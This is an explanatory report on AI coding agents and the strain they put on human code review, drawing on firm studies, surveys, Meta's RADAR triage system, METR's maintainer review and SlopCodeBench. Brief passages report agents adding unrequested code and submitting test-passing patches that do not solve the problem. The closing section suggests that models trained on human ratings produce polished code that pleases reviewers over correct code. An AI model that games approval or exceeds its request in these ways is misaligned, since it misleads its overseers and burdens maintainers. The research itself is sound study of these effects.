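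Pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. This figure is less favourable to AI than it looks, because it doesn't measure how often AI-labelled pull requests were later undone. Developers can create a revert on GitHub by pressing a button, so they have little reason to ask an agent for one.

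As a more direct test, the researchers checked whether the author of each merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. Bug fixes were more common after AI-authored pull requests, by 5.3 percentage points. But busy developers open more pull requests of every kind, so the researchers ran the same test on new features, which defects should not cause. New features were also more common after AI-authored pull requests, by 4.8 points, and the difference between the two increases was too small to distinguish from chance. Extending the period to 14 days did not change the result.

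This check is sensible but imprecise. After nearly half of all pull requests, the same developer opened a bug fix within a week, and the researchers had no file-level data to link fixes to the changes they repaired. A modest rise in related fixes could therefore go unnoticed among the many unrelated ones. The check also misses fixes by colleagues and defects that surface after two weeks.

Neither measure would catch the faults in the first section's registration page during the month it was merged. Nobody would revert or repair the insecure database command until someone noticed it, perhaps months later, and the needless spreadsheet file would cause no trouble until another developer built on the page.

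Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than new-feature pull requests (2.1-fold) or pull requests overall. The agents may have been introducing new bugs, or developers may have been clearing old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they couldn't see the company's issue tracker. Agents also make bugs easier to fix, so a developer who would once have reverted a bad change may now ask for a quick fix instead. That would keep the revert count low even if defects became more common.

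The merge rate is even harder to interpret. It fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as a slight drift. But the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15% while the total tripled, so the number that did not merge grew about fivefold. Some of these may still have been open when the data ended, but others will have taken up reviewers' time and produced nothing. A high merge rate is also weak evidence that the changes were good once a company approves some of them automatically.

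The researchers therefore claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and they say they cannot rule out some harm to it. If agents had been breaking the product every week, the reverts and repairs would very likely have shown it. Detecting outages, security holes and code that is slowly becoming harder to change would require different measurements over a longer time.

### Longer queues at hundreds of other companies

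One company can have unusual habits, so a broader study by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, is a useful comparison. They use records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, to compare firms before and after they adopted AI tools. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November 2026 version of the study, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

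After firms adopted coding agents, their pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself grew by similar proportions. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. The firms also put an estimated 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into coding. The number of finished tasks recorded in their issue trackers rose by only 13.7%, a result the economists call borderline.

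The October version of the paper had somewhat different data and lower estimates, so its figures don't belong in the same calculation. In that version, the share of pull requests that a human reviewer sent back for corrections almost doubled, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). The average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

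This does not necessarily contradict the single-company study, where the number of review rounds was flat, because the two studies make different comparisons. Chen and Stratton compare whole firms before and after adoption. The single-company study compares AI-authored and other pull requests by the same person in the same month, when both kinds face the same tired reviewers and the same rules. If reviewers became stricter with all pull requests, the second comparison would not show it.

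The fall in human attention at the single company is a more substantive difference. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most overloaded teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but he withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's results. The typical firm in their data seems to have accepted a longer queue and read more carefully. Automated review probably explains much of the contrast. In the October version, 80% of firms had some AI review tool, but AI took part in only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Infobae. At the company with the mandate, AI reviewed 84%. That company also had a public target that counted merges, which rewarded anything that got changes through faster.

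Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer either. Their study counted reported defects directly, which the single-company study did not, and so strengthens the case against a sudden collapse in quality. Neither study has data on outages, however. In one of the economists' 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the employer required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

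The estimate for finished work has changed as the study has grown. Jellyfish described a preliminary version with 500 companies and 100,000 engineers, which found no significant increase in features shipped, and neither did the October version. The November version found a 13.7% increase of borderline significance, which may reflect better tools, more practice with them or more data.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Coding activity rose by 180% with autonomous agents, according to Quartz (2026), but the gains shrank at later stages of the work. For conversational assistants, an earlier kind of tool, Quartz reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more releases. Most of that gain disappeared before review began, so review can't be the whole explanation. Developers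 probably threw away some of those lines as drafts, and releases vary in how many new features they contain.

### Deciding which changes people should read

Meta has had the same problem at a larger scale. Over a year, pull requests per developer rose by 51% and significant lines per pull request by 106%, according to Houck (2026) in *What are code reviews even for?*, a newsletter from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. Together, these increases mean about three times as many significant lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

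Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which sorts changes by risk. It uses static analysis, machine learning and a language model to approve some low- and medium-risk changes automatically, and it sends riskier ones to people. By the time of Houck's article, it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and let over 331,000 into the code. Those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them about a third as often. The low rates suggest that RADAR can identify safe changes fairly well, which is what a company with too few reviewers needs. They don't show that it reviews better than people do, because it selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Meta's engineers acknowledge that people may learn less about the code when they review less of it.

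This matters because reviewers are hard to replace. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. New employees can't take over those reviews until they have learned that part of the program, and reviewing is one of the main ways to learn it. A company that automates too much of its review may later lack people who can judge the changes that still need a human.

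*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends that companies set goals for the coverage and depth of review alongside any goal for output, and decide in advance which changes can be approved without human review. The company in the study seems to have moved towards automatic approval only after the queues had formed. It would have been better to decide in June 2025, when the chief technology officer set the target, because doubling the pull requests per engineer, with the same proportion of engineers reviewing, was bound to double each reviewer's load.

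## What reviewers say they lack, and what they do

The records of the company that doubled its pull requests show how many comments reviewers wrote, but not what made reviewing hard. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers about this at a large multinational software company where most developers have AI tools. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the study as an intern there. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most with very heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code and used 2,590 responses from July and August 2026.

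In the survey, 62% of respondents agreed that keeping up with the volume and pace of review was difficult, and 18% disagreed. Among those who had also reviewed code before their colleagues used AI, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said easier. About 9% of the people invited by email responded, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to do so.

The table shows how often respondents had particular difficulties and how this had changed since authors began using AI. For the last two columns, respondents relied on memory, and only about 240 to 320 people answered each question. Of those who answered, the rest saw no change.

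| Difficulty | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| I spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
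| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| I lacked the author's reasoning | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

### Authors who have not read their own change

Several interviewees described authors who submit code they don't understand. One reviewer would ask why an author had not done something differently and be told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." The reviewer then has to work out alone whether the choice was sensible. If it wasn't, the author may just pass the reviewer's comment to the agent. One interviewee spent much more time on reviews because he was in effect coaching the agent through its user.

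Reviewers also can no longer save time by reading a trusted colleague's work less closely than a newcomer's, because a colleague's record is weak evidence about the quality of code that the colleague may not have read. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as she would an intern's. In addition, 62% of respondents said reviews felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed.

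Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and that the same mistakes kept coming back, but survey respondents more often said that both problems had become rarer. The interviewees reviewed far more code, some of it in old codebases where agents tend to miss unwritten conventions. These problems may therefore be worst for the few people who do the most reviewing.

### More changes, and bigger ones

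The size of changes was the most common complaint in the table. A reviewer has to hold more of the program in mind to judge a larger change, then start again for the next one. Of the respondents, 56% found review more draining than before and 24% did not.

Managers and authors add to the pressure. One interviewee complained that leaders see an agent finish a job in 40 minutes and forget that someone has to review it. Another mentioned a target of three merged pull requests a week. A third said hurried authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

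Code that changes quickly is also harder to judge. One interviewee's team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, so nobody could tell what merging any one of them would do.

### Working out what a change is for

Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem. AI tools partly explain the shift because they can catch small errors first. But 44% also said authors discussed designs with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Prototypes are now so quick to build that reviewers may first see a design along with the finished code, when changing it is more awkward.

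Agents also add code nobody asked for. One interviewee often found code for needs the project didn't have and asked whether the author meant to include it. Authors often said no. If the reviewer doesn't ask, the team has to maintain the extra code.

The table shows that descriptions lacked context less often than before, but authors were also less often able to explain their changes. Agents probably account for both, since they write a full description of every change, even when the author hasn't thought about it. Interviewees said such descriptions often leave out why the author made the change. However, about as many respondents said they lacked the author's reasoning more often as said they lacked it less often. The evidence that authors can't answer questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that reviewers have less information overall.

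### AI review and the difficulty of keeping up

Newman and colleagues found that people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't. People who saw more AI comments on the changes they reviewed did not find it easier to keep up either.

This doesn't show that the tools are useless, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to adopt them. One interviewee built a review agent when he realised that reviews could fill eight hours a day. He might well report more difficulty than a colleague with three reviews a week, even if the agent saves him hours. The survey also had almost no comparison group without AI, since 93% of respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they reviewed. And a tool can shorten each review without making it easier to keep up, if the number of reviews grows enough to offset the time saved.

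Of the respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had improved their speed. But these are impressions, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on AI and not read a change closely enough. A better test would give AI review to randomly chosen teams, then compare their workload and missed defects with those of the other teams.

### A proposed chain from faster code to weaker review

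Agarwal and colleagues offer a theory of how these difficulties connect, with 26 factors and 67 causal links. They used a language model to label 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then built the theory largely by hand.

The main chain of effects starts when agents produce code faster, which gives each reviewer more to read. Many reviewers respond by reading less closely. They get through the queue but miss more problems, so the quality and security of the code suffer. Others spend more of the day reviewing, which protects quality until they tire and start reading less closely too.

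Agents' code is harder to review partly because it looks polished, which makes reviewers less careful. Often, there is also no way to find out why it was written the way it was, so even a careful reviewer has to guess what it should do before checking whether it does. By contrast, reviewers who are suspicious of AI code read it more closely, but also more slowly.

The theory also includes a loop in which people who skim changes learn less about the program, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. Automatic review can speed up this decline if it replaces human reading, or slow it if it handles routine checks and leaves people time for the rest of the review. Practitioners disagree about whether fully automatic review improves or harms the code.

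Newman and colleagues' respondents reported having more to review, reading less thoroughly and feeling more tired. But neither study measured whether reviewers missed more defects.

The two papers also differ on the shift towards design and intent. Newman and colleagues think it could make human review more valuable. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that reviewers who concentrate on the big picture gradually lose their grasp of the code, even when they pay close attention. The survey doesn't settle this, since 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase and 38% disagreed.

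### What the review records show

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. The pull requests came from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and 61.38% of them had no recorded review. The paper's text gives 40.34% as the share for reviews by people and AI together, which brings the total for the three kinds of reviewer to about 109%. The table below instead uses 31.09%, which is the share calculated from the paper's counts.

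| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.38% | – |
| AI only | 7,625 | 22.70% | 58.77% |
| People and AI | 4,034 | 12.01% | 31.09% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.92% | 10.14% |

People therefore left a recorded review on about 16% of the pull requests. Someone may still have looked at some of the other 84%, because the study counts a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone approved it. At the company in the previous section, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment. The person who ran the agent may also have read the code before opening the pull request. That could explain some of the fast merges in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026), where 28.3% of agents' pull requests merged within a minute.

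The low figure also depends heavily on the project. In projects where the researchers could compare agents with humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of humans'. In the remaining projects, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agents' pull requests, based on the paper's counts. Much of the apparent neglect of agents' code may therefore come from projects that record little review of any code.

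However, in projects with both human and agent authors, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-authored pull requests. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people evaluated the agents' code.

Review habits may also have changed since the study by Duma and colleagues, which used AIDev, a dataset first published in July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues collected data over a longer period from 2,860 GitHub projects. In those projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for human-written pull requests stayed near 14%.

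Whether those reviews were independent depends on who counts as the author. In an average project, 48% of human-authored pull requests had a reviewer other than the person who opened them. For agents' pull requests, the share is about 25% if the person who ran the agent counts as the author, and about 66% if the agent does, because that person then counts as an independent reviewer. The lower figure is more useful for judging oversight, because someone who has just asked for a change is badly placed to notice that the request was wrong.

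### Why merge rates are a poor measure of quality

Studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's and whether maintainers accept them more often. Many use the same dataset, AIDev, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that the results depend on which agents, projects and cut-offs each study includes. They add that the same figure can have opposite causes. For example, a pull request may be merged quickly because it was easy to check or because the reviewer skimmed it.

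The acceptance rate a study reports can depend heavily on which agents it covers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,799 closed pull requests with human comments. Maintainers merged 71% of those by OpenAI's Codex but only 54% of those by Devin, another coding agent.

The researchers read 353 of the rejected pull requests to find out why maintainers turned them down. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the code didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as when someone had already solved the problem or the pull request was only a trial. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

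The reasons for rejection can change which agent ranks higher. Clear failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections in the sample but 24% of Devin's. If the same shares hold for all rejections in the study, about 14% of Codex's pull requests and 11% of Devin's were clear failures, although Codex had a much higher merge rate. The gap in merge rates is therefore not evidence that Codex was better. These estimates don't show that Devin was better either, because the difference is small and the unexplained rejections could easily reverse the order again.

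The merge rate also counts all merged pull requests as equal successes, even when the agent needed help. Of 364 merged pull requests, 7.7% were merged after the agent revised them in response to feedback, and another 7.7% after a reviewer added code to complete them. A further 79.1% had no visible round of corrections. Some of those were presumably good from the start, and others may have had faults that nobody noticed.

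### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Newman and colleagues asked respondents to pick the two most helpful measures from those they had used or seen. The most popular was an expectation that authors review their own change before submitting it (27%), followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent and decisions (26%). The next three were writing down unwritten knowledge about the codebase (19%), encouragement from management to review (16%) and a rule that a change must be ready before anyone asks for a review (15%).

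These figures favour common measures, because respondents couldn't pick what they hadn't seen. More respondents knew of self-review than of stated intent, but among those who knew each measure, about 72% picked stated intent and 66% picked self-review. The survey also measures only what respondents found helpful, which may differ from what catches defects.

**Author self-review** addresses the complaint about authors who can't explain their changes, and it gives the work to the person most likely to know what the change is for. However, the survey question covered both reading the change oneself and running an AI review tool on it, and only the first ensures that a person has read the code. A team that adopts the rule should therefore expect the author to answer questions about the change without asking the agent.

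**Stated reasons** also have support from outside the company. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that AI authorship alone did not make them reject a change. Their willingness to review it depended on a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would respond to comments and maintain the code after merging. Some projects already require part of this. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects. Of these, 74% required human involvement and 51% required authors to disclose AI use. Disclosure is probably less useful than human involvement where nearly every change involves AI.

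Dao and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request after feedback if its description included a plan. They detected plans by looking for words such as "plan:" or "steps:", and they suggest quickly rejecting complex changes without one. But an agent can add a plan to any description in seconds, so reviewers would soon be unable to use this rule to separate good changes from bad. A plan is more useful if the author wrote or approved it before the agent started.

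**Smaller changes** are an obvious response to the most common complaint, but only 18% of respondents had seen a team block changes above a certain size, so there is little experience to judge by. Dao and colleagues found that size was the main predictor of how many comments and reviews a pull request would get. None of these studies tested whether splitting large changes helps reviewers find more defects. Splitting also doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and it can hide faults that depend on several parts, as the Bun port showed for changes far too large for one reader. It works best when each part makes sense on its own. Cutting a tangled change into ten dependent pull requests may only leave reviewers with the same problem as the team that couldn't tell what any one merge would do.

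**Triage by risk** has the best evidence from real use, mainly from Meta's RADAR system. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains how RADAR decides which changes can skip human review. A model ranks every change by how likely it is to cause an incident. By default, a human-authored change qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. For one of Meta's coding agents, the limit is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for types of task with a good safety record. An AI reviewer must then classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

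In the paper's example of the model's accuracy, the 10% of changes the model rates riskiest include 60% of those that cause incidents. This is useful for deciding where to send reviewers first, but the other 90% still contain 40% of the harmful changes, so RADAR needs its further checks. A smaller company may lack the incident history to train such a model.

Dao and colleagues tried to predict review effort instead of risk. Their model flagged a fifth of agents' pull requests when they were opened, and that fifth included 69% of those that would attract the most comments and reviews. These predictions could help a maintainer plan the week, but they're a poor reason to reject a change, since an important change may attract many comments and a small one with a security hole might attract none.

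**AI review before human review** was the highest-rated use of AI in Newman and colleagues' survey, and 69% of respondents had used it or seen it used. An author who runs the tool first has to sort the useful comments from the mistaken ones, but the reviewer gets a cleaner change. However, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% found them too long or complicated that often. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which proposes a different AI reviewer, says existing ones comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security.

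Authors may accept every comment without thinking. One interviewee had seen people introduce new faults by following AI comments that sounded reasonable but made no sense. An author who hands the comments straight back to the agent adds no human judgement, and the reviewer may trust the change more because it has already passed a review. Teams can reduce this risk by asking authors to record which comments they rejected and why, which also gives the reviewer some of the missing reasoning.

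## Code that passes its tests: what maintainers refuse and what accumulates

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked project maintainers whether they would merge agents' changes that had already passed the tests. This measures the quality of the agents' code more directly than merge rates do.

The changes came from agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from twelve open-source projects. For each problem, an agent receives the repository as it was before the fix and has to write a patch (a set of changes) that solves the problem. An automatic grader then runs hidden tests from the original human fix.

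METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the problems, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

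The maintainers worked on GitHub, as usual, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This made the standard easier for agents to meet than it would be in real life.

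### Allowing for strict maintainers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. They rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals were probably over small points on which reviewers differ. METR therefore compared the agents with the human patches and not with a perfect score:

adjusted score = model's merge rate ÷ human merge rate

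If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The grader's scores don't change, because every human patch passes the tests.

After this adjustment, the grader's scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers'. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that agents passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged patches for about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would refuse about two in five of the patches that passed, which METR describes as roughly half.

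The baseline is the least certain part of the calculation. With only 47 human patches, the true merge rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would vary from about 16 to 30 points, so it would not disappear. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their own projects, which would have raised the baseline and made the gap look wider than it is.

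The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the differences may come from the reviewer as much as from the project.

METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches across 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. The check was small, and a later section describes audits that found many faulty tests in coding benchmarks.

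### What was wrong with the refused patches

METR sorted the refusals by seriousness. The mildest were for code quality, such as bad style or breaches of the project's conventions. Other patches solved the problem but broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. The Decoder quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals were for basic functional errors. Maintainers noticed these errors by reading the code, but the tests missed them, even though checking behaviour is what tests do best.

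The types of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Many of Claude Opus 4's remaining failures were only about code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on that. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Claude models.

Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The findings therefore don't show that agents are unable to write mergeable code, and METR doesn't claim they do. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. That seems likely for style, because a team can write down its conventions for an agent to follow. It is less likely for patches that pass the tests without solving the problem, because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong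 until somebody reads the code or writes a better test.

The results matter most to people who use benchmark scores to forecast what agents can do. METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact values are uncertain because the benchmark has few long tasks, but METR is confident that the grader's results greatly overstate the horizon.

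It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but when METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Larger changes and newer models

The human patches in the study changed about 17 lines on average, far fewer than many of the changes that overwhelm reviewers. METR had previously studied larger changes in *Research Update* (2025), where the human versions averaged over 500 lines. In that study, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

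The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other quality problems. One did not implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

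METR calls these estimates very rough, and four passing pull requests are too few for reliable percentages. The researchers were also not maintainers of the projects. But the one fault all four shared was missing tests, which maintainers in the later study were told to overlook, so that study's results may leave out a lot.

One task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes stays whole. The agent's version counts the places where one character ends and another begins, adds one, and then checks whether the result is zero, which it can never be. No test can detect the useless check, because the function returns the same results with or without it. A maintainer still has to read the line and work out that it does nothing.

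Nobody seems to have repeated either study with models from 2026. The nearest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), an article on a software vendor's blog, experienced open-source maintainers developed the benchmark's criteria for whether a change is fit to merge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest tasks, at 13.4%. This score can't be compared with METR's results, because the tasks are different and it covers only the hardest of them. But it suggests that passing a maintainer's review was still difficult for a leading model in June 2026.

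### Agents that extend their own code

A slightly clumsy patch may cost little by itself. The cost comes later, when somebody has to build on it, and most benchmarks end before that happens. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, made agents live with their earlier decisions. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output produced in bulk.)

The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The tool must next handle JavaScript and C++ as well, then search by code structure, repair what it finds, and finally support three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version around Python has to rewrite much of it or add a special case for each language.

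At each stage, the agent sees only the new request and the files it left behind, not its earlier conversation. The requests describe the program's external behavior and leave its internal design to the agent. The hidden tests include all those from earlier stages.

The researchers measured two kinds of decay. They call the first **structural erosion**, which happens when an agent keeps adding to functions that are already complicated instead of writing new ones. To measure it, they used cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. They gave each function a weight, which they call its mass:

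mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and ten simple functions with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines, which have a mass of 10 each. Its erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67. If a programmer splits the big function into five with a complexity of 5 each, erosion falls to zero. The cut-off is abrupt, since a function with a complexity of 11 counts in full and one with 10 doesn't count at all, but it makes the score easy to interpret.

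**Verbosity** is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated. The researchers wrote 137 rules that flag wasteful patterns, such as creating a variable and using it only once, and added a check for duplicated blocks of code. If the rules flag 250 lines of a 1,000-line program, the duplicate check flags 250, and 60 of those lines are flagged by both, verbosity is (250 + 250 − 60) ÷ 1,000, or 0.44.

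None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. This measure is harsh because one early mistake can make all the later stages fail. When only the tests of each stage's main features are counted, GPT 5.5 passed 66.8% of the stages and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 67.3%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions at or above the complexity limit rose from 3.6 at the first stage to 23.7 at the last. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240. Users could type each of seven options with a space or an equals sign, and the agent wrote a pair of nearly identical branches for each option when one short helper function would have handled them all.

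The average cost of a stage also rose 2.2-fold, and agents passed the main tests at fewer of the later stages. The messy code may have caused part of this, but the programs were also bigger by then and the requests may have been harder. The researchers could separate these causes by giving some agents a clean, human-written program at a late stage and comparing their results with those of agents that continue from their own code. The benchmark doesn't include this comparison because it is designed to make agents build on their own decisions.

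### How the agents' code compares with people's

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The table shows the averages for those projects and for the agents' code, with GPT 5.5 on its own for comparison.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| All agents | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT 5.5, told only to solve the problem | 0.49 | 0.32 |
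| GPT 5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to agents on verbosity, because the researchers based some of the rules on wasteful code they had seen agents write. People may have wasteful habits that the rules don't cover. This unfairness matters less for the growth in verbosity, which came almost entirely from duplication. Over a run, duplication grew by 96%, while the density of rule violations grew by 0.3%.

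The researchers also report that erosion grew about five times faster in agents' code than in people's. But they compared growth per stage, in which an agent adds a whole feature, with growth between two commits sampled from a project's history. The work between sampled commits may be as small as a spelling correction or may span many other commits. It is more reliable to compare how often code got worse over time, which happened in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects.

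The last row of the table shows the most encouraging result. When the researchers gave GPT 5.5 a list of wasteful and over-engineered patterns to avoid, its code was less eroded than the average human project and nearly as concise. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.3 Codex also improved. The code of GPT 5.5 and GPT 5.3 Codex still got worse from stage to stage, so the researchers conclude that prompting doesn't stop the decay. But for a team with a program of ordinary size, starting with much better code may matter more than slowing its decline.

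With the instruction, GPT 5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of the stages instead of 14.8%, a difference of 11 stages, and each stage cost 11% more. The fall in correctness may be partly chance, as GPT 5.3 Codex's strict score didn't change. The improvement in quality may also look larger than it is, because the instruction lists the kinds of pattern that the rules detect. An agent could avoid those patterns and still design the program badly.

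### Writing again what the project already has

Duplication makes later changes harder because anyone who fixes a fault in one copy has to find and fix the others. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) suggests that failing to find the original is not the main reason agents duplicate their own code, so better search tools would leave much of the problem in place. In the study, agents worked through a series of requests in real repositories. They almost always found the relevant code they had written earlier, but their reuse rate fell from 83.9% to 69.1% as the work went on.

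In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same habit in real pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They focused on functions that do the same job as an existing one but are written differently, because ordinary duplicate detectors tend to miss them.

To find these, they used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that do similar things. For each new function in a pull request, they calculated its similarity to every function already in the project and kept the highest value. The pull request's score was the highest of these values, so one close copy was enough to give it a high score. They left out functions that an author had only moved or renamed.

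Agents' pull requests had an average score of 0.2867, which is 1.87 times the average of 0.1532 for people's. The difference was statistically significant, but it comes from 617 pull requests in one project, crewAI, because the calculation took too much computation to run on more.

The scoring method may also exaggerate the difference. A pull request with ten new functions has ten chances of a close match, so if agents add more functions, they will score higher even if each function is no more repetitive. The paper doesn't adjust for this, or explain how it scored pull requests that added no functions. The score also measures only resemblance, and two functions can look alike for good reasons, such as testing similar features. The finding fits the other evidence on duplication, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

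Agents and people differed little on more familiar measures. In the larger set of 3,858 pull requests in Python projects, both added almost the same number of lines per file, and few changes by either made the code notably more complex.

### Why reviewers were not more critical

Huang and colleagues also used a model to classify the emotions in the review comments. Most comments on both kinds of pull request were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests showed more neutrality, joy and sadness, while comments on people's showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

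Like Agarwal and colleagues, the researchers suspect that polished-looking code makes reviewers less careful. A reviewer may, for example, not check whether the project already has a function for the job. The researchers attribute the polish to training on human ratings, which can reward answers that please people over correct ones.

They did not test this explanation. They measured redundancy in one project and emotions across all the Python projects, so they don't know whether reviewers were kind about the pull requests that repeated existing code. Simpler explanations are also possible. People may write more neutrally to a machine because they have no working relationship with it, and many comments on agents' pull requests are just instructions to the agent. The emotion model was trained on general English, so it may misclassify technical remarks.

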